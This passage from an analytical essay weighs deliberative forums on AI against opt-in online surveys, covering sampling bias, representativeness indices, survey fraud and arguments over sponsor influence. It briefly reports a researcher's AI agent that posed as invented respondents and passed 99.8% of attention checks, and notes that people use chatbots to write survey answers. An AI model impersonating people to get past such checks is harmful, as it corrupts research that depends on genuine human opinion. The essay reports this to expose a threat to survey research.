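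Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, describes the usual procedure. Participants come from Prolific, which also supplied participants for the *DeliberationBench* experiment. They spend 30 minutes on Remesh, a website where they answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers, with automatic translation between seven languages. They see more of other people's opinions than they would in an ordinary poll, but the procedure Banks describes has no briefing pack, small-group discussion or questions to experts.

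| Subject | Global Dialogues, sixth round | Industry-wide forum |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an agent acts | About eight in ten preferred agents that ask first in high-stakes settings, even if they are slower | People were more open to risky tasks if the user had to approve the action |
| Money | Hardly anyone delegated financial tasks to AI | People were wary of high-stakes financial tasks |
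| Mistakes | 94% of people who used AI daily at work wanted a person to step in | Not in the public summaries |
| Adapting to culture | Not in the early findings | People wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of guessing |

The figures on the left are early findings from the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta describe the forum's results only in words, so nobody can yet compare percentages.

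The results of the forum and the half-hour survey agree, as far as they can be compared. Both show that people want to approve what an agent does when the stakes are high, so the survey was enough to find this out. The forum's discussions may have shown which safeguards would make people accept which tasks, but the public summaries aren't that detailed. The two results also aren't fully independent. The Collective Intelligence Project helped vet the forum's briefing materials and says that the survey's findings informed the forum.

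The wearables forum suggests that support for asking first depends on the alternatives. The Global Dialogues question contrasted agents that seek permission with faster ones that don't. Americans at the wearables forum rated three possibilities separately. After deliberation, only 46.0% supported glasses that ask permission, while 85.5% supported glasses that record only when the user tells them to. Glasses and agents are different products, and the samples came from different populations. Even so, people may support being asked first mainly because they prefer it to not being asked.

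The Collective Intelligence Project told a reader that the survey round used a "stratified representative sample" from around 70 countries. According to Banks, Prolific divides the world into regions and allocates places in proportion to their populations. In regions with many Prolific members, it also stratifies by sex and country. In regions with few members, people from any country in the region can take part on a first-come, first-served basis. This method fills quotas for each stratum from an opt-in pool, whereas a stratified random sample would draw people at random from the population of each stratum.

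Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how well the rounds matched the world's population. Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project, so this is an unusually frank piece of self-examination. The index starts with the difference between each group's share of the sample (p) and its share of the population (q):

index = 1 − ½ · Σ |p − q|

The index is 1 when a sample matches the population exactly. If a population were half men and half women and a sample were 60% men, the index would be 1 − ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.9, because a tenth of the sample would have to be replaced to match the population. The sixth round scored 0.995 on gender alone but 0.341 on combinations of country, gender and age. Even an ideally allocated sample of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79 on those combinations, because there are more than 1,000 of them.

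The round had 1,037 participants. Hadfield gives the design effect for country, gender and age as 2.69, which would give an effective sample size of 385. Hadfield's figure is 202 because it also excludes respondents who could not be matched to a population group, apparently about half. With about 17 people per country on average, the survey cannot reliably describe most individual countries, whereas each national forum was designed to describe its own country. A low score does not prove that online recruitment is at fault, because the World Values Survey, which uses probability samples, averages only 0.195 on the same measure. Its average is low because it covers fewer countries.

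### False answers in opt-in polls

Recruiting the right mix of people doesn't help if some of them are not who they claim to be. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, based on two YouGov surveys of England and Wales. Monthly churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 had apparently risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. The British Social Attitudes survey, which selects addresses at random, showed no such revival. Both YouGov samples had more than 10,000 people, so random error doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that some members of opt-in panels click through surveys for the money and claim to be young because young respondents are in demand.

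Automated respondents are a newer threat. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that fills in surveys while keeping to an invented age, income and personality. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. His experiment shows that such fraud is possible and cheap, but it didn't measure how common the fraud is.

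Real people also use chatbots to answer surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) report that 34% of the Prolific members they surveyed said they had done so for questions that require a written answer. This is especially awkward for a survey about AI, because a researcher could mistake a chatbot's opinion of chatbots for a person's. Global Dialogues also relies heavily on written answers, though the time pressure of a live session may discourage people from copying them from elsewhere.

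Probability panels are harder to infiltrate because nobody can volunteer for them, but few of the people invited end up taking part. In a March 2025 survey of its panel of randomly selected Americans, Pew Research Center got answers from 3,605 of the 4,045 members it sampled, or 89%. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who declined to join the panel or left it, was 3%.

Live video discussion should screen out most automated respondents. One person can run an agent on hundreds of surveys at once, but a forum takes about six hours of real time for a single payment, and other participants expect to see a face and hear a voice. But in 2023, Democracy Technologies saw silent participants with their cameras off. A person, or perhaps an agent in a later forum, could sit through the weekend that way and then fill in the final survey. Administrators can see how long everyone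 has spoken, so Stanford could check whether silent participants gave different answers. Neither the 2023 report nor the wearables report includes that comparison.

Video also can't verify the control group, because its members never appear on camera. Suppose people who answer seriously rate a proposal 8 on average, but 10% of the control group answer at random and average 5. The control group's average would then be 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7. If the video sessions had kept all such people out of the forum, participants would start 0.3 points higher even if their opinions were the same as those of the serious respondents in the control group. The random answers would also reduce any measured change in the control group by a tenth. These errors are small compared with the largest effects of the 2023 forum, but they would grow if more people answered at random.

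### The argument for considered opinion

The case for preferring a forum's results to a poll's does not depend on better recruitment. It is an argument about what people would think if they had considered the question, and it has three premises:

1. The participants resemble the public in their opinions as well as their demographics.
2. The materials, the experts and the discussions gave them a balanced account of the issues.
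3. They reached their final opinions by weighing reasons.

If all three premises are true, and other people would respond to the same reasons in the same way, the results show roughly what an informed public would think. If any of these assumptions is false, the final survey still shows what these participants came to think, but not what the country would come to think.

The evidence on sampling bears on the claim that the participants resemble the public, and that claim is weakest on questions where chatbot users and non-users disagree. Deliberation cannot correct an unrepresentative sample, because if the sample contains too many enthusiasts, the group's opinions after deliberation are still mostly those of enthusiasts.

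The organisers can reasonably argue that the materials were balanced, given the outside vetting and the competing experts. Most American participants in the wearables forum agreed that the platform tried to make sure groups considered opposing arguments, but one in five also thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The lab does not report in which direction they thought it pushed.

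Critics are more concerned about the agenda, since Meta helped choose it and paid for the event. Canning Malkin told Democracy Technologies that when governments commission deliberation, they limit it before anyone selects the experts or participants. The same could be true of companies. Malkin and Alnemr's *big tech driven deliberative projects* examines the purpose and remit of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. The industry-wide forum also began with the companies' concerns. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the forum's subject as questions that the AI industry is considering.

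Fishkin usually answers worries about a sponsor by saying that people with opposing interests should have to agree on the materials, and that participants should be free to raise whatever the materials leave out. The results give this some support, since Meta's sample and briefing evidently did not make people agree to everything. In 2023 participants rejected the secret use of past conversations, and in 2025 they rejected glasses that start recording on their own, although a technology company might have welcomed approval of either.

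That answers the charge that the sponsor influenced participants' responses, but not that it limited the questions. None of the 36 proposals in the 2023 comparison covers whether Meta should put a chatbot in its apps at all, who should pay when a chatbot causes harm, or whether a regulator should approve chatbots before release. The wearables agenda was broader, since it included whether governments, companies or nobody should make the rules. Even perfectly balanced materials can only inform people about the options on the list. Letting an independent body choose part of the agenda, or letting participants add proposals, would meet this objection better than more vetting.

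The wording of the proposals can also favour one side. The 2023 participants rated whether chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", which mentions the benefit but not the risk. A poll asking whether companies should keep records of people's private conversations would probably have found less support. Both surveys used the same wording, so it does not explain why opinions changed, but it may have raised the percentages before and after deliberation.

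Another question is whether participants were persuaded by reasons. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has argued that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk, partly because members want to fit in and partly because they mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Fishkin replies that the groups in a deliberative poll are mixed, hear arguments from both sides, and don't have to reach a verdict. Participants record their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, so they can disagree with the rest of their group without facing disapproval.

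It is a good reply, but the published results can't confirm it, because people who adopted a view because a confident speaker held it would also report it privately. The American wearables results contain one small piece of evidence against simple deference to the better educated. Deference should have made the education groups more alike, but the number of proposals on which they differed significantly rose from one to seven. These differences are uncertain, however, because the lowest education group made up only 4.3% of the sample.

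The briefing materials may have mattered more than the discussion. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) that members of a small Australian citizens' jury changed their views mostly while they were taking in information, before the formal discussion. If the same was true of Meta's forums, an organiser could get much of the benefit by sending the briefing pack and videos to a larger sample. Stanford could test this by adding a group that receives the materials but doesn't meet. Comparing that group with the control group would show the effect of the materials, and comparing it with the participants would show the effect of the discussion and the experts.

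A simpler check, which needs no new participants, is whether the people who learned most also changed their opinions most, as one would expect if the information persuaded them. Fishkin and his colleagues have reported this pattern in earlier deliberative polls. Stanford could test for it using the factual questions from 2023, but Chang and colleagues don't report such a test.

Even someone who grants all three premises can object that the rest of the public has not deliberated. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes this argument in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Participants may resemble the public at first, but they resemble it less the more the event changes their minds. She asks why people who did not take part should defer to conclusions they don't share, reached for reasons they haven't heard.

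Fishkin accepts that the two publics may disagree. He treats a deliberative poll's result as a recommendation rather than a prediction of the next poll. It carries weight because people much like everyone else reached it under better conditions for thinking. To give more people those conditions, he and Bruce Ackerman proposed in *Deliberation Day* (2004) a national holiday on which all citizens could discuss an election. A platform without human moderators makes large events cheaper, but they would narrow the gap between the two publics only if far more people took part than the few hundred per country in Meta's forums.

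For a company designing a product, an ordinary poll is a better guide to how people will react at first, because those who buy AI glasses or open a chatbot will not have spent a weekend on the arguments. A forum is a better guide to what they might accept once they understand the choice, or resent once they find out what the company has done. In 2023 the two seldom gave opposite results, and the main exception was on using past conversations without telling the user.
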